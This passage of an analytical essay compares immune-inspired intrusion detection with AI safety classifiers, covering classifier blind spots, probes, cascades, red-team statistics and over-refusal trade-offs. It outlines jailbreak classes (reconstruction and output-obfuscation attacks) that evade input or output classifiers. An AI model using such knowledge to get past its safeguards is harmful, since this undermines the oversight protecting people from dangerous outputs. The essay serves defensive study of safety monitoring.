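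Hofmeyr concluded that reordering the bits makes holes rarer but cannot eliminate them. Suppose that self contains every string that differs from the attack in exactly one bit. Any window shorter than the whole string leaves out at least one bit, and the self string that differs from the attack in that bit agrees with it on the entire window. The attack is therefore a hole however the bits are ordered.

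He therefore also tried two kinds of hashing, which scrambles each string. Substring hashing looks up each byte in a random table and shuffles the results, so different strings always remain different. Linear congruential hashing scrambles strings more thoroughly but sometimes turns two different strings into the same one, which creates a new hole if one was an attack and the other a harmless event.

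Hofmeyr tested both schemes on artificial attacks and measured each set's nearness to self, which is the average share of bits in which an attack string agrees with the most similar self string. The last two columns give the detection rate as a multiple of the rate without hashing.

| Artificial attacks | Nearness to self | With substring hashing | With linear congruential hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
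| Random connections between internal computers | 0.93 | 1.60 | 3.46 |
| Random connections with outside computers | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Random strings | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Detection improved most for attacks close to self, as the theory of holes predicts. For attacks far from self, substring hashing made almost no difference, and linear congruential hashing lowered detection by merging distinct strings. Hofmeyr also computed the highest detection rate that holes would allow for the nearby attacks with a single representation. With enough detectors, the system with several representations exceeded that rate.

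The figure of 3.46 overstates the advantage of the more thorough scheme. That scheme scatters the self strings, so more candidate detectors match one and the program has to generate more candidates. When Hofmeyr compared detection at equal effort, this extra work cancelled the gain, and he chose substring hashing. In the same comparison, simple reordering did worse than no change. Hofmeyr wanted a representation that kept self strings close together and spread attacks far apart, but none of these random schemes is designed to do that.

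Removing holes also removes the tolerance they provide. In *On Permutation Masks in Hamming Negative Selection*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert object that random reordering changes the meaning of the data and breaks up the regions that self occupies. Detectors then cover elements scattered at random across the space instead of the areas around self. Hofmeyr's figures are consistent with a loss of tolerance. In his test week, about 78 harmless connections a day had not occurred in training. With substring hashing, and with one match enough to trigger an alarm, the system caught nearby attacks more often, but it raised about 70 false alarms a day and so tolerated few of the new harmless connections.

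### Holes in a safety classifier

A safety classifier has no stored strings or matching rule, but it does have a representation. An output classifier, for instance, receives the guarded model's answer without the prompt. Let $\phi(e)$ be the part of an exchange $e$ that a classifier $f$ receives. If a harmful exchange $e_1$ and a harmless exchange $e_2$ look the same in that form, then

$$\phi(e_1) = \phi(e_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(e_1)) = f(\phi(e_2)).$$

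A harmful answer that reads exactly like a harmless one is a hole for any classifier that receives only answers. The classifier must pass both or block both, however large it is. Adversarial training cannot help, because adding the harmful answer to the training data gives the same text two opposite labels, and any training that raises the text's score enough to flag it also flags the harmless answer.

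Cunningham and colleagues found attacks of this kind when they tested their implementation of the earlier constitutional classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately. They describe two classes of blind spot. *Reconstruction attacks* scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and have the guarded model reassemble them. *Output obfuscation attacks* have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

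Only some of these attacks exploit a true hole. In a reconstruction attack, the prompt contains all the pieces and the guarded model can assemble them, so an input classifier receives the information it needs. Its blind spot is a gap because it lacks the ability or training to use that information. Cunningham and colleagues also note that many disguised answers use encodings that a reader can decode without the prompt. An output classifier that misses these answers also has a gap. When the key to the disguise is only in the prompt, however, an output classifier may have a true hole.

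Disguising an attack makes it less effective, much as a virus would be if it had to be written entirely from segments of an existing program. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very difficult science questions, with and without two attacks that combined both techniques. The model answered 74.2 percent correctly without an attack, 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. A jailbroken model is less dangerous if it gets most of its chemistry wrong. The difference between the two attacks still concerned the researchers, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

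### Letting the classifier read both sides

The remedy was to change the representation. An exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, together with the preceding conversation. Cunningham and colleagues expected the change to help against reconstruction attacks as well as disguised answers, because models often reassemble the pieces in ways that resemble the ciphers input classifiers learn to block.

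The researchers used their ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training, because it already worked well on whole exchanges. This makes the comparison unusually relevant to holes, since the new system did not depend on a new set of training attacks. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of representation. The old system checked answers with a smaller model, while the new one used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 to check whole exchanges and cost 50 percent more to run. The two systems also guarded different models, although the researchers argue that this mattered little.

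### The cascade and the probe

To reduce the cost of running a single exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two. A small model checks all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to a larger one, which they trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the small model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut that cost by a factor of 5.4.

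They then replaced the small model with an activation probe that reads every layer of the guarded model. The probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin identically but only one turn harmful, and no classifier could give them different scores during the shared opening. Ordinary training would push the probe's score on that harmless opening towards one half.

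The researchers changed the training in two ways. They first average the probe's raw score over $M = 16$ consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot cause an alarm:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^\top\psi_{t-k} + b\right).$$

They then weight the loss at each token by how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

$$L = \sum_t \omega_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

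Here $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, $\ell$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour suspicious tokens. A token that looks harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. If the probe confidently flags a token anywhere in a harmless exchange, that token gets a large weight and adds a lot to the loss.

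Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded, a lower rate than for the small classifier from the cascade and almost as low as for the one trained from Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. They estimate that, for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

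Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's gave the best results. This combination did better than two separate text classifiers, for a reason similar to Hofmeyr's argument for using several representations. The probe reads activations rather than text, so it and the text classifier tend to miss different attacks. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same distribution of examples.

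Anthropic adds that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The test on stored exchanges cannot confirm this, because nobody designed the attacks in those exchanges to fool the probe.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges the decision depends on a weighted sum of both raw scores:

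$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The combination can help only with exchanges that the probe passes on, so the second representation covers fewer of the first one's blind spots than Hofmeyr's parallel sites did. The low threshold for passing exchanges on reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it.

### What the red-team counts can show

The table compares all four systems, using the same definition of a high-risk vulnerability as before. Cunningham and colleagues report the counts and rates, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

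| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
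| Probe with text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate per query, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. For the exchange classifier, for example, the lower end is the rate at which two or more vulnerabilities would appear only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would appear only 2.5 percent of the time.

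The intervals for the first two systems overlap almost completely, and a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If both systems had the same true rate, the 15 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance. The red-teaming therefore doesn't show that reading both sides of the exchange reduced the number of vulnerabilities, although the argument from holes gives good reason to expect it.

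Together, the three later systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 4 or 5 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new representation and how much from newer classifier models. The intervals probably understate the true uncertainty, because one skilled participant may send thousands of queries, so the queries are not independent.

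The red-teaming rules also changed between systems. For the last two, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes should have made participants more effective, so the later systems probably faced a harder test. Participants took 33 hours on average to find each vulnerability in the cascade. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system, they found only one, which took 30 hours.

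The 0.05 percent refusal rate in the last row comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, which the system scored in a trial that did not affect users. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original constitutional classifiers. The improvement is much smaller against Cunningham and colleagues' own reimplementation of that design, which refused 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The rate is a share of all traffic, so it may include some requests that deserved refusal.

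None of these intervals accounts for more capable attackers. Participants found no fully universal jailbreak for the cascade, and zero successes in 569,000 queries would put the rate below about 0.0065 per thousand. But the outside experts mentioned earlier did find such jailbreaks. The interval reflects only how much luck may have affected this group's results, and a more capable group has a different rate.

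### Holes or gaps?

For a large text classifier, most blind spots are probably gaps rather than true holes. A fine-tuned language model can learn very complicated distinctions, so if two texts differ, some setting of its parameters can in principle separate them. True holes remain only where the classifier's input doesn't contain the difference, and an exchange classifier still has some of these. Two people may ask the same question and receive the same answer, one for a safety course and the other to learn the last step in building a weapon. If nothing in the conversation reveals their purposes, no classifier that reads only the conversation can treat them differently.

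An activation probe is much simpler, and it can have holes in the exact sense. Suppose that an attack's activations $\psi$ are a weighted average of the activations $\psi_i$ of harmless examples, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

$$w^\top\psi + b = \sum_i \lambda_i\left(w^\top\psi_i + b\right).$$

The attack's score is the same weighted average of the harmless examples' scores, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. Any linear probe that flags the attack therefore also flags at least one harmless example. This fits the definition of a hole, with probes in place of detectors, and the attack is again a combination of pieces of self.

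Such holes may be rare in practice because a probe reads many numbers. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each produces about 188,000 numbers per token. In a space with that many dimensions, a new point seldom falls exactly between points from a limited sample. The researchers found that probes reading fewer layers consistently missed more attacks. This could be because those probes have more holes or because they lose useful information about harm.

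The limit on false positives blurs the distinction. In negative selection, a detector must not match any self string. Cunningham and colleagues instead set their thresholds so that each classifier refused about 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary conversations. A classifier may therefore flag a few harmless requests to catch an attack that resembles them. But if the attack resembles a very common kind of request, and the classifier is too weak to tell them apart, catching it would exceed the limit. That attack is a hole for this classifier at this threshold, although a stronger classifier with the same input might catch it.

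To investigate whether a blind spot comes from a gap in the training data or from the classifier's representation, developers can train on an attack that got through and then test the classifier on harmless requests that resemble it. If the classifier learns to catch the attack without flagging those requests, the training data had a gap. If false alarms rise with detection, and a larger classifier does no better, the representation is probably at fault, and more red-team examples will not fix it.

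Gaps are also harder to fill in a classifier than in negative selection. Each new random detector has a known chance of covering any given gap, but another training example helps only with attacks that the classifier learns to treat as similar. A red team can add thousands of examples without covering a technique that none of its members has thought of. Cunningham and colleagues do not describe the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the cascade, so it is unclear from their paper whether more training examples could have stopped these attacks or whether the classifiers needed different information.

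## Self, nonself and danger

Holes are a problem even when the defender knows exactly what self is. In practice nobody does, because a sample of normal events is never complete and normal activity changes after the sample ends. Foreign events are also not the same as harmful ones, so even a detector with a complete and current list of self would raise alarms at harmless foreign events and miss harm that comes from inside the system.

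These three problems need different remedies, although people often treat them as one because they all produce false positives. A longer training period helps with an incomplete sample, and regular retraining helps with change, but neither helps determine whether something new is dangerous.

### An incomplete sample

Hofmeyr's network data show how long it takes to collect a complete sample of self. The week after training contained 869 different connection strings, and 137 of these, or 16 percent, had not occurred in the 43 days of training. A few connections made up most of the traffic, while thousands of others were each very rare. Hofmeyr fitted a curve to these rare strings and estimated that it would take about 9 million connections, or about 300 days, for every self string to appear at least once. He concluded that some false alarms would always occur.

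When a single match triggered an alarm, the system raised 70.3 false alarms a day. Fewer than 20 different new strings appeared per day, but the same new connection set off an alarm each time it recurred. Requiring ten matches cut the rate to 7.8 a day, close to the tenfold reduction that Hofmeyr's simple theory predicts. The higher threshold reduces protection somewhat, because an intruder who makes few connections, or spaces them widely, can stay below it.

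To cut the false-alarm rate further, Hofmeyr relied on a human operator to confirm alarms. He called this confirmation *costimulation*, after the second signal that a lymphocyte needs, besides binding an antigen, before it responds. If the operator does not confirm an alarm within a set time, the system treats it as false and deletes the detector that raised it, so the operator does not have to answer most alarms. The table gives the false alarms per day on the recorded traffic.

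| Matches needed | No costimulation | Deletion after one day | Deletion after about six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The delay matters because a faulty detector keeps raising alarms until the system deletes it. These figures also hold only if the operator never makes a mistake. The test week contained only harmless traffic, so deleting every detector that raised an alarm was always correct. In real use, an operator who overlooks a genuine alarm also destroys the detector that caught the intruder.

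### A self that changes

*Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Aickelin, Greensmith and Twycross, 2013) attributes the many false positives of anomaly detectors to changes in legitimate use. Any profile of normal behaviour therefore has to be updated as use changes. Hofmeyr's system adapted by replacing detectors, and each replacement had to match nothing during a trial period on live traffic.

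To test the method, he trained the system on one week of traffic containing 869 different strings, then ran it for twelve weeks on simulated traffic drawn from about 3,900. False alarms started at around 3,000 a day, fell to 50 after a week and 10 after three weeks, and ended between two and four. The system recovered from a large change, but an operator would have had to deal with many false alarms in the first week.

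Hofmeyr's summary reports less than one false alarm a day. This is based on a result of 0.3 a day from a different simulation, which used a two-day trial period and a match count that decayed over time. The simulated traffic came from a fixed distribution, so self did not change during the run. The best rate on recorded traffic was 2.6 a day, which required an operator to react within six minutes.

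The system keeps learning from live traffic, so an unnoticed attack can become part of self at any time, not only during initial training. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) lists as a general problem of anomaly detection that an attacker may be able to teach the system that an attack is normal. Hofmeyr's method depends on self being more frequent than nonself. He did not think the immune system offered much guidance here, because the body's own proteins change little over a lifetime.

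Safety classifiers largely avoid Hofmeyr's form of the problem because they learn from harmful examples as well as harmless ones. They still need good samples of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. If the training data include nerve agents but little ordinary pesticide chemistry, the classifier may flag farmers' questions about pesticides. Harmless requests also change over time, such as when a newly published software flaw leads thousands of administrators to ask about it in the same week. Developers can retrain the classifier, but they can't assume that newly common requests are harmless, because jailbreaks can also become common.

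### Why most alarms are false

How much a false positive rate matters depends on how rare the harmful events are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, and that a classifier flags 95 percent of these and 0.05 percent of the rest. If $H$ means that an exchange is harmful and $F$ that the classifier flags it, Bayes's theorem gives

$$P(H\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(F\mid H)\,P(H)+P(F\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}=\frac{0.95\times 0.00001}{0.95\times 0.00001+0.0005\times 0.99999}\approx 0.019.$$

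In a million exchanges, the classifier flags on average 9.5 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones, so about 2 percent of its flags are correct. Catching every harmful exchange would barely change this. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produced a million log records a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66 percent of alarms would be correct if the detector caught every intrusive record, and 58 percent if it caught 70 percent of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be correct even if the detector caught every intrusive record. Axelsson expected the staff to ignore such a system. Nobody had tested this on security staff, but he cited research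 on power station and paper mill operators, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The absence of an alarm is far less reliable than it looks, because harmful exchanges are so rare. In the example with 10 harmful exchanges in a million, more than 99.999 percent of the unflagged exchanges are harmless, but a classifier that never flagged anything would also reach 99.999 percent.

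Red-team data can't reveal the problem because attacks are far more common in them than in deployment. If half the exchanges in a test set are attacks, more than 99.9 percent of the same classifier's flags are correct. Adversarial training may raise the detection rate, but the share of correct flags in deployment depends mainly on the false positive rate and how rare harm is.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detectors based on machine learning were common in research but rarely used in practice. Part of their answer was that errors are more serious in intrusion detection than in, say, product recommendation. They also pointed to the wide variety of normal network traffic and to a "semantic gap": the detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Their most general point was that machine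 learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A safety classifier faces the same difficulty with a new attack family.

Two percent would be far too high if each flag led to a call to the police, but it is fine if a flag only triggers a second automatic check, as in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage systems. If the first stage sends 5.5 percent of traffic to the second and catches 95 percent of the harmful exchanges, harmful exchanges are about 17 times as common in the second stage as in the traffic overall, though still rare, at around 170 in a million.

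### Danger theory

The immunologist Polly Matzinger argued that the immune system does not really distinguish self from nonself. Aickelin and Cayzer explain her reasons to computer scientists in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (2002). The body does not attack food or gut bacteria, though both are foreign. It does attack some tumours, which are self, and it usefully reacts to some of its own molecules when stressed cells display them. The body also changes over a lifetime (a point on which Matzinger and Hofmeyr differ), so a defence that learned self early in life would be expected to attack healthy tissue later.

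Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to danger, which it recognises by damage. Cells that die from injury or infection release distress signals, while cells that die in the normal, programmed way do not. These signals prompt nearby antigen-presenting cells, which collect fragments of whatever is around them, to carry the fragments to a lymph node and show them to lymphocytes. In effect, the immune system treats anything near the damaged cells as a possible threat.

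The theory builds on the older two-signal model from which Hofmeyr took costimulation. Signal one is the match with an antigen, and signal two is confirmation, which for Matzinger means that the antigen appeared in a dangerous setting. A lymphocyte becomes active if it receives both signals, dies if it receives only signal one, and does nothing if it receives only signal two. Active lymphocytes return to rest after a short time.

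These rules inevitably cause some mistakes but later correct them. During an infection, lymphocytes that match harmless molecules in the danger zone also receive signal two and become active. After the infection, the harmless molecules remain but the distress signals stop, so those lymphocytes receive signal one alone and die.

Aickelin and Cayzer wanted to know whether the danger theory was useful to engineers. They didn't defend it as biology, where it was controversial, and they noted that the nature of the danger signal was unclear, that some damage, such as a surgical cut, calls for no immune response, and that autoimmune disease remained hard to explain. Their suggested danger signals for computers included abnormal memory use, inappropriate disk activity, unexpected file changes and program crashes. They proposed replacing physical nearness with signs of a causal connection, such as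 two programs starting at about the same time or using the same files. A detector would then respond only to suspects connected with some damage, and nobody would have to map all of self.

Somebody must now define danger, which arguably only moves the problem. Aickelin and Cayzer replied that danger is tied to something real, while nonself is just a region in a space of features. This seems right where damage can be measured. But their list of candidate signals also includes the presence of nonself, which brings back the old difficulty, and they conceded that the choice of signal might decide whether the approach worked. The approach also accepts some loss, because a danger signal appears only after damage has begun. They therefore asked for signals that appear "after limited infection".

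### The dendritic cell algorithm

The dendritic cell algorithm, named after a type of antigen-presenting cell, is the best-known attempt to put danger theory into a program. The original version had more than ten parameters and many random steps, which made it hard to analyse. *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) describes a simpler version without the randomness.

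The program receives two streams of data. The "antigens" are the names of suspects, such as the identification number of a running process each time it makes a system call. The "signals" are measurements of the whole computer's condition, a danger signal $D$ and a safe signal $S$. The program then works as follows:

1. It creates a population of artificial cells, usually 100, and gives each a different lifespan.
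2. When an antigen arrives, the program hands it to the next cell in rotation, which stores it.
3. When new signals arrive, every cell subtracts $S + D$ from its remaining lifespan and adds $k = D - 2S$ to a running total.
4. When a cell's lifespan reaches zero, the program records its total and its stored antigens, then resets the cell.
5. At the end, the program calculates for each suspect the share of its appearances that were in cells with a positive total. A share near 1 means that the suspect was usually active when the computer showed signs of danger.

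For example, a cell with a lifespan of 100 might receive the signals $D=40$, $S=10$ and then $D=45$, $S=5$. Its lifespan falls by 50 each time, so it runs out after two rounds, with a total of $20+35=55$. Because this total is positive, it counts against every process the cell has stored. With steady signals of $D=15$ and $S=22$, the cell lasts three rounds and finishes at $-87$, which counts in favour of the stored processes.

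Greensmith and Aickelin tested the program on a recorded session in which someone ran a port scan from the monitored computer. The danger signal was the rate at which the computer sent network packets, and the safe signal was high when that rate was steady. They set the alarm threshold at 0.69.

| Process | Share of appearances in danger |
|---|---|
| The port scanner | 0.969 |
| A process that launched the scanner | 0.830 |
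| The command shell | 0.623 |
| The remote login service | 0.202 |

The program put all four on the expected side of the threshold without a training period. However, the test had only 38 pairs of signals, and the threshold came from the ratio of danger to safe signals in the same data. The command shell, which counted as normal, scored close to the threshold because it was active at the same time as the scanner. The original algorithm had given the shell a score of 0.711, which is above this threshold.

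### Is it only a linear rule?

Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, showed that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a collection of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries. In the deterministic version this is easy to check. A cell that has collected $n$ pairs of signals has a positive total exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(D_t-2S_t)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \bar D>2\bar S,$$

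where $\bar D$ and $\bar S$ are the averages over the cell's life. Every cell applies the same rule and differs from the others only in the period over which it averages. The programmer fixes the weights in advance, so the rule doesn't learn from data either. A linear rule on raw memory use, for example, cannot treat both very low and very high use as dangerous, though Aickelin and Cayzer had suggested that very signal. The programmer would first have to convert it into a distance from the normal level.

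Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin (2013), in *Theoretical Formulation and Analysis of the Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, accept that the signal step is linear but deny that the algorithm is just a collection of linear classifiers. The linear step only establishes whether something went wrong. The whole population of cells identifies the cause by connecting possible causes with signals over many overlapping periods.

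This reply is fair about the algorithm's purpose, but it doesn't show that the extra machinery is worth having. Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues (2013), in *Quiet in Class*, tested part of that machinery on 100 artificial datasets. Each contained long stretches of normal and anomalous readings, which overlapped to varying degrees. The dendritic cell algorithm made fewer errors than an ordinary linear classifier that judged each reading alone. It made more errors than a trained linear classifier whose scores they combined over a period of time. A period of fixed length worked better than one that varied as a dendritic cell's does. The researchers, who included Greensmith and Aickelin, warned that "fixing" the algorithm in this way might leave nothing of it. They did not test how well it identifies culprits, so the reply about the population remains untested.

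The deterministic algorithm probably did not fail just because it was linear. A simple rule can work well if its inputs already contain the distinction it needs to make. The design that did best, a trained linear score combined over a fixed window, is close to Cunningham and colleagues' activation probe, which also averages its scores. The probe learns weights for about 188,000 numbers, whereas the deterministic algorithm uses fixed weights for two.

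### The same question from different people

The inputs to a safety classifier often don't contain that distinction, because people with opposite purposes can have the same conversation. A worried parent and a poisoner may both want to know which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed. Researchers call such knowledge *dual-use*. Hofmeyr met the same difficulty in his network, where some events were legitimate only at some times, and he acknowledged that his system could not always classify them correctly.

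He had let the network's normal behaviour define what was allowed, whereas AI developers write the definition down. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers follow a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content that are permitted and forbidden, which the developers also use to generate training data. In Anthropic's illustration, a recipe for mustard is allowed and a recipe for mustard gas is not. In less clear cases, a policy can separate general explanation from working instructions, or treating a poisoning from making the poison. The classifier then judges what the answer contains, which it can at least read, instead of who is asking and why.

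A simple calculation shows what such a policy has to settle. Let $\pi$ be the share of people asking a given question who would use the answer to do harm. Let $c_h$ be the expected harm from answering one of them, and $c_r$ the cost of refusing one innocent person. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone when

$$\pi\,c_h>(1-\pi)\,c_r.$$

If a harmful use is a million times as bad as a needless refusal, refusal is right once about one asker in a million is dangerous. It may therefore be reasonable to refuse many innocent experts who ask about biological weapons, but not many who ask about lock-picking. People can disagree about the numbers, which can't be learned from any amount of training data.

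Red-team examples can be misleading. When a red-teamer gets an answer to a forbidden question, the attempt counts as a success by definition, so the exchange enters the training data labeled as harmful. But a student may ask the same question in the same words. Training on the red-teamer's exchange teaches the classifier how to label the text under the policy but gives it no information about the student's purpose.

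Over-refusal tests measure how often models refuse harmless requests. For *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui and colleagues had a language model turn toxic requests into harmless ones that still sounded toxic, and used other models to screen the results. They added 600 toxic prompts to the resulting 80,000 harmless ones so that a model could not score well by answering everything. Across the 32 models they tested, those that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. *FalseReject* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, found that over-refusal persisted across 29 models, but that training on harmless examples of this kind reduced it substantially without making the models less safe overall. Some of the trade-off therefore comes from gaps in the harmless training data, but filling those gaps will not remove the part that comes from identical requests made for different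 purposes.

These tests consist almost entirely of borderline prompts, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. A rate for all traffic, however, can hide wrong refusals concentrated in a small group. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of exchanges, one exchange in a thousand comes from working microbiologists, and all the wrong refusals fall on them. The classifier would then refuse half of the microbiologists' exchanges without other users noticing a problem.

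### What could serve as a danger signal

If the text alone can't reveal a person's purpose, a developer can look for evidence elsewhere, as danger theory recommends. How much a signal $s$ helps depends on how much more often it accompanies harmful requests than harmless ones:

$$\frac{P(H\mid s)}{P(\neg H\mid s)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(s\mid H)}{P(s\mid \neg H)}.$$

Suppose one in 10,000 users means harm, and a signal is 50 times as common among those who mean harm as among the rest. Then about one in 200 users who show the signal means harm, which would justify a closer look but hardly an accusation.

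Account history is the quickest signal to use, because the developer already has it when a request arrives. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than one, much as Hofmeyr's system waited for several matches. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.05 percent would give only about one innocent user in 50,000 three or more flags in 100 exchanges. In practice errors cluster, and a toxicologist who asks about poisons every working day may collect three flags in one morning. Accounts shared by many people raise the problem of the command shell again, since one person's conduct makes the others look suspicious. Using history also requires the developer to keep people's conversations and link them together.

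A user's history can also supply a safe signal. For example, a developer might answer researchers more freely once they prove where they work. Verification takes days instead of seconds, excludes people without an institution, shows the developer who is asking about what, and gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts.

Real-world outcomes are the closest equivalent of Matzinger's dying cells. Hofmeyr considered what counts as damage to a computer and found that only some kinds are visible from inside. An attack that overloads a machine slows its responses, which other machines can measure, but an intruder who copies secret files may leave it working perfectly. Harmful answers from an AI model are more like the file theft, since the model works normally throughout and the damage happens to somebody else. A distressed cell is part of the body that the immune system protects, and it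 signals on the spot. A poisoning victim has no connection with the company whose model gave the advice, and investigators may take months to trace the poisoning to the model, if they ever do. Such evidence may still come in time to stop further harm from fraud or malicious software, where the first cases are limited and victims report them, but with a weapon that could start an epidemic, there may be no limited outbreak to learn from.

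The remaining option is human review, which is again costimulation. In the example with a million exchanges, reviewers would have about 510 flags to read. At five minutes each, they would spend more than 42 hours finding nine or ten harmful exchanges, and in the other 500 cases a stranger would have read an innocent person's conversation. Innocent users would also have to wait. Hofmeyr imagined a version of his system that blocked suspicious connections by itself, and described a legitimate user who tries something new, finds it blocked, and waits perhaps half a day before trying again. A reviewer can ask that user what they were doing. A reviewer who checks a flagged chemistry question without asking the user has little more to go on than the classifier had.

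## Scaling

Human review costs more as traffic grows. Artificial immune systems had a scaling problem at a much earlier stage, because generating enough detectors took too long.

The number of candidate detectors a program must draw grows exponentially with the size of self, unless the defender raises the matching threshold $r$. But raising $r$ by one divides the number of strings each detector covers by about $m$, the number of symbols in the alphabet, so the number of detectors needed grows roughly as $m^r$. Hofmeyr's network system could work with 5,000 detectors partly because it described each connection in only 49 bits.

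### Kim and Bentley's test

Those 49 bits leave out everything that happens inside a connection. *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (Kim and Bentley, 2001) tested negative selection on a much wider definition of self, with 33 fields that included the number of packets in a connection, errors in its opening exchange, and whether it used a port with known weaknesses. Kim and Bentley divided the range of each numerical field into intervals that held equal numbers of records, so each connection became a string of 33 symbols from an alphabet of ten.

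The traffic came from a public collection recorded over 15 to 20 minutes. One part contained no intrusions, and four others each contained a simulated intrusion, such as password guessing or a scan. Kim and Bentley sorted the normal connections into 13 groups and used only one group, which held 192 connections to outside mail servers. They generated detectors from 154 of these connections and kept the other 38 to measure false alarms.

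They first used the 1994 formulas to calculate how many detectors would miss 20 percent of nonself strings.

| Threshold $r$ | Detectors needed | Candidates predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 21,953 | no run reported |
| 4 | 535 | 955 | no valid detector after a day |
| 9 | 643,775,165 | not given | one valid detector per 2.6 candidates |

They chose a threshold of 9 because it produced a valid detector in a reasonable time, about 72 seconds on a 400 MHz computer. They then generated 1,000 detectors in each of five runs, which took about 20 hours per run. The next table gives the average share of each test set that the detectors flagged.

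| Test set | 100 detectors | 1,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion 1 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| Intrusion 2 | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| Intrusion 3 | 11.1% | 15.9% |
| Intrusion 4 | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Random strings | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Normal connections kept for testing | 7.9% | 12.6% |

Generating the 643,775,165 detectors needed for an 80 percent detection rate would have taken about 1,429 years on the same machine. Kim and Bentley estimated that computers would need about 35 years of progress to do it in an hour. Both estimates were for one small group of connections from less than 20 minutes of traffic. They concluded that negative selection should only filter out bad detectors, and that clonal selection should produce the good ones.

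The printed count is probably too high. With these settings, the formula they cite gives about 71 million detectors, which would take about 160 years. That is still far too long, but the formula also fits their data badly. At a threshold of 4, it predicts that more than half of all candidates will pass the check against self, but none passed in a day. At 9, it predicts that almost every candidate will pass, but more than 60 percent failed. A thousand detectors also caught about a thousand times as many random strings as the formula predicts.

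The likely cause is that many fields hardly varied. If most connections have the same value in a field, several of the ten intervals contain that value, and a random detector matches the field far more often than one time in ten. In that case, the detectors were much more general than the formula assumes, and the defender would need far fewer of them to cover random strings.

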